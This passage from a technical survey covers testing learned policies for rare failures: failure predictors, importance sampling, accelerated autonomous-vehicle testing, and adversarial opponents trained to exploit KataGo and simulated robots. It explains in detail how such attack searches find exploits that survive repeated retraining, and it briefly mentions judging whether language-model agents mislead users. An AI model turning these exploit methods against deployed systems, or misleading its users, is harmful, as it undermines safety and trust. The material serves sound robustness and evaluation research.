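The entries are average numbers of failures, and the ranges cover the variants. INDAGO's recommended variant, which starts from recorded failures and changes one setting at a time, found 50% more failures than ranking did across the three tasks. In parking and driving, though, the advantage came from the starting points. From random starts, INDAGO did worse than ranking in parking and about the same in driving.

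When Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failing configurations, the policies learned to pass them, so none of the configurations had been impossible.

They also tested policies with few recorded failures, 17 in parking and 13 in driving. For these they trained a second predictor on how close each episode came to failing, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the track. In driving it found 10 failures, compared with 3 for the pass/fail classifier and 2 for replaying old failures. On the humanoid it found 12, compared with 3 and 1 respectively, and in parking the two predictors each found 3. A graded measure in the training log is therefore worth using, even when the evaluator cares only about outright failures.

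### Imagining the episode

INDAGO's classifier uses only the starting configuration and the outcome. *DreamTest* (October 2026) also uses the record of the steps in between. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the policy's action. Given a new configuration, the network generates several imaginary episodes. At each step it estimates the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending is a failure. If an imaginary episode has a 20% chance of ending early, with a 90% chance of failure, and otherwise ends later with a 10% chance of failure, its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The configuration's score is the average of these episode scores.

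On INDAGO's three tasks, each search had 50 real runs. In parking, the best combination of this predictor and a search method found 14.5 new failures, compared with 11.2 for the best combination using another predictor. The counts were 21.5 and 17.6 on the humanoid, where the difference could be due to chance, and 12.2 and 6.8 in driving. Random testing found fewer than one failure each in parking and driving, and at most four on the humanoid. These results come from averaging the predictions of ten networks, each of which takes 20 minutes to an hour to train.

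Predicting how the episode would unfold helped most in driving. When the researchers used the same trained network to predict failure directly from the configuration, accuracy on their main measure fell by more than half in driving. It hardly changed for the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

No search method was best everywhere. In driving, ranking random candidates, as Uesato and colleagues had done eight years earlier, found 12.2 new failures, while the evolutionary search found 3.8. An evaluator with a new policy won't know in advance which method will work better, so the gain in practice may be smaller than in a comparison of the best combinations.

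*DreamTest* also measured how far the labels in a training log go out of date. When recorded configurations were rerun with the finished policies, 2% of the outcomes changed in parking, 8% on the humanoid and 10% in driving. Most recorded outcomes are passes, and the recorded failures changed much more often: roughly 60% of them in parking and on the humanoid, and nearly 40% in driving, were now passes. Some of the changes are due to chance, because the humanoid and driving simulators are partly random and each configuration was rerun only once. Even so, an evaluator who judges a predictor by its accuracy on the old log is partly measuring how well it predicts the failures of earlier versions of the policy.

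The *DreamTest* researchers also counted how often a search that starts from recorded failures returns those same failures. In driving, the evolutionary search guided by their predictor returned an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, and 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures already in the log. The researchers suspect that the search stayed at these failures because the predictor was so accurate near them. INDAGO's large driving counts may also include copies. When the *DreamTest* researchers used INDAGO's type of classifier with the same kind of search and counted only new failures, they found 0.4 in 50 runs with one classifier and 5.5 with ten.

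An evaluator needs to remove at least the exact copies of a failure, but near-copies can remain. *DreamTest* counts a configuration as new if any setting differs after rounding to four decimal places, so a tiny shift in the car's starting position would make it new. The evaluator still has to group similar failures, and can reduce repetition with a search that rewards variety, such as Bartlett and colleagues' extension of INDAGO.

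### Weighting failures back to the operating distribution

None of these counts is a failure rate, because the searches favoured configurations that looked dangerous. But if the evaluator knows how much more often the test draws each configuration than ordinary use would, they can correct the counts for this bias. Statisticians developed this method, called importance sampling, for rare events long before anyone applied it to learned policies.

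Let P(*x*) be the probability of configuration *x* under the operating distribution and f(*x*) the probability that the policy fails on it. The failure rate is the sum of P(*x*) f(*x*) over all configurations. Now choose another distribution Q, called the proposal, and multiply and divide by Q(*x*):

p = Σ P(*x*) f(*x*) = Σ Q(*x*) × [P(*x*)/Q(*x*)] × f(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over configurations drawn from Q, in which each failure counts as W = P(*x*)/Q(*x*) failures. So the evaluator draws *n* configurations from Q, runs the policy on each and computes

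p̂ = (1/*n*) Σ W c(*x*, *Z*),

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, as before. If the test draws a configuration 100 times as often as ordinary use would, a failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true failure rate on average over many repetitions, as long as Q gives some probability to every configuration that can both occur and fail. A bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't make it wrong on average.

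Suppose the evaluator suspects the five dangerous values in the first warehouse, perhaps because a search has already found one collision. The proposal draws each of them with probability 1/2 instead of 1/10 and splits the remaining half equally among the nine other values of that setting. Slope, crowding and aisle width keep their usual distributions.

All five dangerous values now occur together in 1 of every 32 tests, so 1,000 tests produce about 31 collisions. Each collision has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032. The estimated collision rate is 31 × 0.00032 / 1,000, or 0.99 in 100,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

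The average of the squared weighted outcomes is 0.00032²/32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. Subtracting the square of the failure rate, 10⁻¹⁰, gives a variance of 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ per test. Dividing by 1,000 tests and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or about 18% of the failure rate. Random testing has a variance of about 10⁻⁵ per run, so it needs about 3.2 million runs for the same precision.

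An evaluator who was certain that a collision requires all five values could skip the tests and calculate the probability as (1/10)^5. The proposal is useful because the evaluator might be wrong. About 16% of its tests contain exactly four of the dangerous values, so the evaluator would soon notice if four were enough for a collision.

### The square-root rule

The best proposal is the one that gives the least variable estimate. Since every proposal that meets the condition has the same average, this means minimising the average squared outcome, Σ P(*x*)² f(*x*)/Q(*x*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is never less than the square of Σ P(*x*) √f(*x*), and it reaches that minimum when

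Q(*x*) is proportional to P(*x*) √f(*x*).

Uesato and colleagues therefore test each configuration in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. If two configurations are equally common in use but one fails 81% of the time and the other 1%, the first should get 9 times as many tests, not 81 times as many.

Testing configurations in direct proportion to their failure probability can eliminate the whole benefit of predicting where a policy fails. Suppose a policy fails 25% of the time on a risky 1% of configurations and 0.01% of the time on the rest, for an overall failure rate of about 0.26%.

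| Rule for choosing tests | Share of tests on the risky 1% | Tests needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1% | 38,000 |
| In proportion to failure probability | 96% | 38,000 |
| In proportion to its square root | 34% | 3,200 |

Direct proportion gives the ordinary configurations so few tests that a single failure there counts as 26, and most of the error depends on whether one happens to turn up. Whenever every configuration has some chance of failing, this rule is exactly as noisy as random testing.

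The two rules agree if each configuration always passes or always fails, because 0 and 1 are their own square roots. The best proposal then tests only failing configurations, every test has the same weight, and the error is zero. Nobody could construct this proposal without already knowing the failure rate, but it shows why a good predictor helps so much. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on language models that rarely make mistakes, uses direct proportion as its ideal, which is right only when each configuration always passes or always fails.

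In practice, Uesato and colleagues replace f with the predictor's output. They draw configurations from the operating distribution and keep each with probability √f(*x*), so a configuration with a predicted failure probability of 4% has a one-in-five chance of being kept. They run the policy only on the kept configurations and divide each failure by √f(*x*). They then multiply by the average of √f over a very large random sample, which takes little compute because it requires only predictions. If the predictor is off by a constant factor, the error cancels out, as it does in ranking.

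The predictor doesn't have to give true probabilities. *DreamTest*'s score, for instance, is only a ranking, not a failure rate, because its training gives extra weight to failures. An evaluator could still use it to build a proposal distribution and correct the estimate with importance weights. The study used the score only for search, so how much effort this would save is unknown.

### How much testing this saved

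In 2018, Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. They determined the true rates from 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

| Task | Random testing | Guided by the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

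A factor of three is a loose standard. For a policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes, any estimate between 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 37,000 would meet it.

These savings are much smaller than those for finding a failure, which were about 200-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. A search can stop at the first failure, but estimating the failure rate requires sampling all the weaknesses that contribute much to it, including those the predictor ranks low.

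Even a rough estimate can be enough to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never fallen, so random testing couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor-guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select on average. The failure rate rose and fell during training, and the last version wasn't the best, so a team that releases the latest version by default may release one that fails more often than an earlier one.

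### When the predictor ignores a failure region

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low nearly every time. Suppose the warehouse robot has a second flaw and also collides at load 8, glare 3, battery level 5, floor type 1 and speed limit 2, which doubles the true failure rate to 2 in 100,000. The evaluator doesn't know about this flaw and uses the same proposal as before, in which each of the new values has a probability of only 1/18.

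The new combination now comes up about once in 1.9 million tests. In 1,000 tests the evaluator will almost certainly miss it and report a rate of about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. The error calculated from the results will still be about 18%, because the results contain no sign of the missed combination. The combination will turn up in about one in 1,900 such evaluations. Its weight is 1.8⁵, or about 19, so that single collision will push the estimate to about 1.9%, nearly 1,000 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average only because of these rare overestimates, which doesn't help an evaluator who runs the test once.

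*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimator can collapse even when the proposal produces more failures than before. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) similarly cautions that, for language models, the method can reweight only the failures that the altered model produces.

The standard precaution is a defensive mixture, which draws some of the tests from the operating distribution itself. If half of the tests come from there, no weight can exceed 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to keep its weights bounded. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) also uses a mixture to keep every scenario possible when testing a four-legged robot that fails about 3.6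 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, random testing would take about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

In the warehouse with one flaw, a half-and-half mixture raises the error of 1,000 tests modestly, from 18% to 25%. With two flaws, it prevents the extreme overestimates, but the usual result is still half the true rate because the 500 random tests have only a 0.5% chance of hitting the second flaw. A mixture protects against a large region that the predictor has missed, but hardly at all against one as rare as the known flaw.

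Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided tests side by side. If the random tests find several failures, the evaluator uses the estimate from those tests, and otherwise uses the estimate from the guided tests. At worst this takes twice as many runs as random testing alone. They also point out that a predictor trained on weaker versions of the policy tends to overestimate danger, which makes it less likely to miss a region where the policy fails. Their humanoid predictor also raised its prediction for poses unlike any in the training log. That seems a sensible default, since an evaluator has least reason to trust a low prediction for an unfamiliar pose.

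### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

Importance sampling is especially attractive for testing cars because crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic. But the evaluator can't fully specify a traffic scene at the start, because other drivers keep making new decisions, partly in response to the car under test.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the probabilities of other drivers' manoeuvres during the run. The method starts from a traffic model that gives the probability of every manoeuvre in every situation. At each moment, the program multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger. The program makes the challenger's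 dangerous manoeuvres more likely and leaves everyone else driving normally.

The weight of a run is the product, over all moments, of each manoeuvre's normal probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a driver would normally cut in dangerously at 1 moment in 10,000, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. A run with one such cut-in gets a weight of about 1/1,000. Each moment when the driver could have cut in but didn't multiplies the weight by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, so 20 such moments increase it about eightfold. Weights can therefore vary widely when runs are long. Changing the probabilities for only one vehicle at a time, and only when a crash is possible, limits this variation.

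The tested car's chance of crashing is unknown, so the program uses a model of a human driver in place of the car. This model serves as the failure predictor and has the same weakness. If the car's software mishandles a manoeuvre that any human would cope with, nothing in the model would lead the program to make that manoeuvre more common.

The companion study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software designed to drive without human supervision in a limited area. The software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, which has roundabouts, traffic lights and an urban main road. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

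A car that crashes once every 330 miles hardly needs an accelerated test, because 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce about 30 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate with an error of about 18%. The method would be more useful for a car as safe as a human driver, which would take about 10 million miles to crash 30 times. The Autoware result shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but it is not a demanding test of the procedure's precision.

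The laps also exposed specific faults. In a small roundabout, the software sometimes got stuck after replanning its path around a vehicle that was edging in. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a designer would have been unlikely to choose. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. The software also took its right of way when other drivers clearly weren't going to stop, which led to several crashes. And it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions didn't account for traffic lights. The Autoware manual already listed that limitation.

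Liu and colleagues also ran a hand-built test of 14 basic driving skills, and the software failed eight. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs in which one crossed elsewhere. The designed cases made that weakness obvious in 33 set-ups, but they could not have given a crash rate.

The estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the traffic model, because every weight includes the model's probability for what the other drivers did. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of such crashes will be half the true rate. Running more laps will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

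The data contain too few driver errors, so Liu and colleagues make each simulated driver occasionally fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle. They adjust how often this and other errors happen until the simulated crashes match police-style categories such as rear-end and head-on. When all the simulated drivers were human-like, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is encouraging, but it partly results from the tuning. It also doesn't show whether people drive differently around an automated car, for example by pulling out in front of it because they expect it to stop.

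The figure of 3.01 per 1,000 miles covers only mistakes in deciding what to do. It omits detection mistakes, which are another large source of error, because the researchers gave the software the true positions of all the other vehicles instead of making it detect them with cameras and laser sensors. A crash caused by failing to see a cyclist at dusk, for example, could not happen in this test.

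## Training an opponent to beat the policy

In the Autoware tests, the other drivers behaved like ordinary people who occasionally did something dangerous. A search can instead train another agent to make the policy fail, as Humeniuk and colleagues did with the second car in their highway tests. Board games are good for studying this kind of search because the rules specify which moves the opponent may make and who has won.

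In a game, the policy's input includes every move the opponent makes. If the opponent makes 100 moves and has 200 options each time, there are 200¹⁰⁰, or about 10²³⁰, possible sequences. Improving a fixed list of moves doesn't work well, because a change to the tenth move changes the policy's replies and can make the 90 moves after it useless or illegal. The evaluator therefore searches for an opponent, meaning a rule that picks a move in any position.

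The evaluator first freezes the tested policy so that it stops learning. The opponent then has an ordinary learning problem, because the policy's replies are a fixed part of its environment. It plays many games, receives a reward for each win, and becomes more likely to make the moves that led to wins. Researchers call an opponent trained this way an adversarial policy.

### Best responses and exploitability

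The best response to a policy is the opponent that holds it to its lowest average result. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, exploitability measures how far that result falls below what perfect play would guarantee:

exploitability(π) = v* − min over *o* of V(π, *o*).

Here V(π, *o*) is the average result of policy π against opponent *o*, and v* is the average result that perfect play guarantees.

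Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so v* is 0. A policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is always to play paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter. The policy then averages −0.25 per game, so its exploitability is 0.25. A learning algorithm that stopped early might produce an opponent that plays paper 60% of the time, and rock and scissors 20% each. This opponent gains only 0.10 per game. An evaluator who had found only this opponent could conclude only that the exploitability is at least 0.10. Every learned opponent likewise gives a lower bound on exploitability, because none can do better than the best response.

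A trained opponent can miss a large share of a policy's exploitability, even when the policy is very simple. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained opponents against poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. The learned opponent found 98.9% of the exploitability of a strategy that plays at random, but only 69% for a strategy that always calls. An older method designed for poker found 64.6% for the random strategy. It found 99.1% for the always-call strategy because it assumes that the other player will always call.

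An evaluator who doesn't know which method suits a policy can run several and report the strongest result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this with three opponents, each built by a different method. Evaluators can also test the searcher on policies with known weaknesses. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, makes such policies by mixing near-perfect play with random play in a game small enough for exact calculation. When a learned opponent finds no weakness in a larger game, the study reports exploitability as below what the method can detect rather than as zero.

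A strong fixed opponent doesn't replace one trained to beat the policy. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues found that a near-perfect program won only about 30% of what a best response would have won against a weak learned policy. Perfect play protects a player from exploitation, but it isn't aimed at the other player's mistakes. Random play at rock-paper-scissors can't be exploited, yet it only breaks even against a player who always chooses rock.

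Exploitability is too coarse a measure for games like chess and Go. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it wins. In their chess experiment, their method beat a program that had trained on 50,000 batches of data but not versions that had trained on 100,000 or more. They think the opponent never won a game against the later versions, so the pass/fail score gave it nothing to learn from. This makes the result hard to interpret, since the later versions may have been much harder to exploit or the search may have failed to get started.

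### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues were the first to train opponents of this kind against robot policies, in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In one of their simulated games, a two-legged runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over or lost its way. Training the adversarial blocker took less than 3% as many steps as training the runner.

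The researchers checked whether any strange behaviour would also beat the policy. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so strangeness alone did not explain the search's success. In a penalty shoot-out between two robots, however, random and motionless players won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found that making one member of a team act at random greatly increased the team's failures. Without testing random or motionless opponents, an evaluator could credit the search with failures that any odd opponent would cause.

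Gleave and colleagues also hid the blocker's position from the runner, which then beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time. This shows that the runner was physically able to win, so the failure was valid, and that the adversarial blocker had won by changing what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. Hiding the blocker doesn't solve the problem, though, because the ordinary blocker then won 78% of the time.

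Further training taught the runner to beat this blocker. When the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new blocker that succeeded by physically obstructing the runner. But the robots were not very good at their games to begin with, and a more capable policy might not have such weaknesses.

### The first two exploits of KataGo

Go programs are far better than any human, so they are a stronger test. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the other's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these studies began, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. The number of visits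 is roughly how many positions the search examines before each move, and more visits make KataGo stronger but slower.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that choose moves in a similar way, except in how they predict the other player's replies. A Go program normally looks ahead by assuming that the other player chooses moves as it does. These opponents instead ran KataGo's network on each imagined position to predict KataGo's reply. This requires being able to run the network on any position, but not access to its internal numbers. The predictions leave out KataGo's own look-ahead, because including it would have taken much more computation.

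A new opponent with random network weights would lose every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo that didn't look ahead, then moved to later versions and more search per move as its win rate rose. The failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues also learns first from weaker versions of the policy being tested.

A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. In the first exploit, the opponent induced KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The opponent won 99.9% of games this way against a version that didn't look ahead. A developer could dismiss this as a technicality, because people playing each other would usually remove hopeless stones before counting. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change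 the outcome, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

They ran the search again on the patched program and found the cyclic attack, which is much harder to dismiss. The opponent puts down a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which an amateur would do almost every time, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the opponent captures the whole ring.

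This opponent won 97% of 1,000 games against the strongest 2022 network at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the network is far stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it loses to amateur Go players.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the opponent's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie described a similar approach in a livestream, playing messily like a very weak program until the AI goes wrong. He was speaking casually, not reporting a test of a current program.

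Another way to test a Go program is to search directly for difficult positions. Lan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added two meaningless stones to positions from recorded games. This could make KataGo choose a losing move at 50 visits in 58% of the games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* objects that these positions are unrealistic, because KataGo would have had to choose one of the meaningless moves itself. A trained opponent avoids this objection because it reaches every position by playing legally against the real policy.

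### Hand-written positions and renewed search

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. He later added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. A developer who tested KataGo only against the known attack would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

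Wang and colleagues instead trained their opponent further against the new versions. It won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, again with a cyclic attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, revised January 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated the search against two later networks. Both had received more than twice as much training on hand-written and other known attack positions.

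| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's visits | Opponent's wins | Opponent's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger-ring cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
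| May 2024 | Larger-ring cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The researchers estimate that the December 2023 network is already superhuman at 64 visits, so all its losses in the table are at settings where no human could expect to beat it in a normal game.

The "gift" opponent exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, so the recapture is illegal, and a group of the opponent's stones that had seemed lost survives. The mistake is surprising because KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. Hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack could not have tested for this weakness. The search started from an early opponent that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, which encouraged exploration of other strategies.

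In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift opponent and the new cyclic opponent to the training games. Against the May 2024 network, the gift opponent's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic opponent's rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But another search then produced the larger-ring opponent, which won more than half its games even at 65,536 visits. Because that search started from a good cyclic opponent, the extra training took only about 0.7% as much compute as KataGo's own training. The last column of the table also includes the compute used to train the earlier opponents from which each search started.

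These win rates can't show whether KataGo became easier or harder to beat from one version to the next, because each one also depends on how well the search went. The larger-ring opponent won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the opponent trained specifically against that network, even though the larger-ring opponent had received only about a quarter as much extra training. The earlier search had missed a better attack, so the 27% understated the network's weakness. Testing old and new opponents on every version, as Nugent and Deng did with failing scenes across vision models, corrects some of this error with little extra work.

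### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

KataGo's developer devoted only a small share of training to countering these attacks, so a more determined effort might have worked better. Tseng and colleagues tried this, starting with the 2022 network and the original cyclic opponent and repeating two steps.

1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest opponent and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that opponent levels off.
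2. Freeze KataGo and train the opponent against it, until the opponent wins most of its games or uses up its compute.

In every round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest opponent at 256 visits and kept its defences against the earlier ones. After the ninth round of retraining, the researchers trained a ninth opponent against the retrained KataGo. That opponent won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, using 26% as much compute as the defended program.

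This opponent may have benefited from following KataGo through every round, so the researchers also trained a new opponent against only the final version, starting from the same early, non-cyclic opponent as in the gift search. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. It had learned another cyclic attack, in which KataGo makes a fatal connection when a capture elsewhere would save it. A second new opponent, which started from the original cyclic one, won 91% of games at 512 visits, using 9% of the defender's compute.

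The new opponents could beat KataGo without looking further ahead than it did. Both had used 600 visits, slightly more than KataGo, but when the researchers cut these two and the gift opponent to 64, all three still won 55% to 91% of their games against KataGo at 512. The first new opponent won 13% of its games without looking ahead at all.

The defence made KataGo harder to beat at high visits. The two new opponents won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original opponent against the undefended network. Their training had stopped making progress, and nobody knows whether more training would have helped. The original opponent also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) before suddenly finding a strategy that worked at high visits. An evaluator who had only the two new opponents might have judged KataGo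 safe at 4,096 visits, but the ninth-round opponent won most of its games at that setting.

In earlier rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth opponents did poorly against the versions they trained against, which could similarly have suggested that those versions were secure. The ninth opponent later beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues think that the weaker opponents had got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

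Over the nine rounds, training the opponents took 5,114 GPU-days and retraining KataGo took 282, so finding an attack took about 18 times as much compute as fixing it. This is encouraging for a defender who only has to fix attacks that someone else has found, but a developer who wants to fix them before release must also run the search. The compute needed for the search limited this experiment to nine rounds.

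The retraining also made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network that the retraining started from won 66% of games against the final version. Both are still far better than any human, so this small loss of strength would be worth accepting if the defence were complete.

The cyclic attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, but a person who knows how to stop one can stop the others. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular variants without learning a general defense. This may be partly because each opponent began as a copy of the previous one and all of them used rings. A larger and more varied set of attacks might have worked better, and Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to produce one. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, warns of a related risk, that a policy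 trained against a weak attacker becomes robust only to that attacker.

### Changing the network

The weakness might have come from KataGo's type of neural network, a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board more directly. At 65,536 visits per move, the program won two of three games against professionals.

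The original cyclic opponent, which had never played the new transformer program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the opponent won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. That training took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the 563 used to train the program itself. The opponent's success shows that convolution is not the only cause of the vulnerability. A larger transformer might do better, although this one misjudged a ring even on an 11 by 11 board, where it has much less input to process.

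The researchers suspect that KataGo's weakness comes from training by self-play, because a program that plays only against itself rarely meets an opponent that deliberately builds strange positions. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found a small-scale version of this problem in noughts and crosses, where they could check every position. A program trained by AlphaZero, the self-play method on which KataGo's training is based, played perfectly, but its network made large errors in judging who was winning, mostly in positions it had rarely or never seen in training. In ordinary games, the program hid these errors by looking ahead at possible moves. Lack of training on such positions can't fully explain KataGo's weakness, because KataGo kept losing to new rings after training on many others.

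### Other training methods and other games

The KataGo results are strong evidence that a program can pass every test based on known attacks and still lose most of its games to a new opponent. They don't show that retraining will always fail, because there were only a few rounds and Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. Go programs trained by self-play may also be unusually vulnerable. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim directly at unexploitable play.

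*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained new opponents against successive frozen versions of Solly, its program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, in a small three-player form of the game. The opponents gained about 1.0 unit per round against a version with 10,000 steps of training, and about 0.25 against much later versions. Solly probably became harder to exploit, even though it never trained on the attacks. But each figure is a lower bound on how much Solly could be exploited, because a better learning algorithm might have found more.

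*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) explains that a player who sticks to unexploitable play gives up the extra winnings available from a weak opponent. In a poker tournament full of beginners, a more exploitable program could win more money. Whether to choose a program by its worst case depends on who will play against it and whether those players can practise against a copy first.

In games that are not zero-sum, the best response may be an unfair test. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best possible driver is exploitable, because driving relies on cooperation. Humeniuk and colleagues' safe-distance rule excludes many deliberate crashes. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses a more general restriction, requiring the adversary's behaviour to be a best response to some possible partner. This rules out pure sabotage that would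 be a bad choice with every partner, but the adversary can still follow a sensible convention that the tested policy doesn't know. For example, the adversary could be a driver who expects others to merge one at a time, while the tested policy has learned to merge only into large gaps.

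## Searching with language models, and testing language-model agents

A warehouse configuration is a list of eight values, so a search algorithm can make a small move by changing one of them. Text has no such measure of distance. Adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and leave the situation the same. The number of possible scenarios is also unlimited, since a writer can always add another person, document or complication. CMA-ES cannot search these scenarios unless someone first reduces them to a set of numbers.

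A language model can search such a space because it can read the results of earlier runs, guess why the policy failed, and write a new configuration to test the guess. When the tested policy is a language-model agent, another model often has to judge the result too, because no simple program can tell whether an agent misled its user.

### Language models as searchers

Puzzles are convenient for studying this kind of searcher because ordinary software can check the results. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (October 2026) used two copies of the language model GPT-6 Astra on planning problems such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares without getting them stuck. One copy, the generator, writes a policy as a set of rules. The other, the adversary, looks for tasks that the rules can't solve.

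1. The generator proposes rules. Software checks that they can never run forever and that they solve every training task so far.
2. The adversary, which has the source code of the program that generates tasks, proposes settings for it, such as the number of boxes. Each proposal has three settings, with 30 random tasks for each.
3. A separate planner tries to solve the new tasks. A task counts against the rules only if the planner solves it and the rules fail or exceed their limits.
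4. The generator sees where the rules got stuck and revises them.

The planner in step 3 prevents the adversary from winning with impossible tasks. The adversary also sees the outcome of every setting it has tried, so it can build on near misses.

The final rules solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, compared with 1,398 for the best conventional planner. In 35 of the 43 sets of puzzles, the adversary never forced the generator to revise its first rules. Those unrevised rules usually did well on the test tasks, but the ones for a puzzle called Nomystery solved only 1 of 30, while the best conventional planner solved 22.

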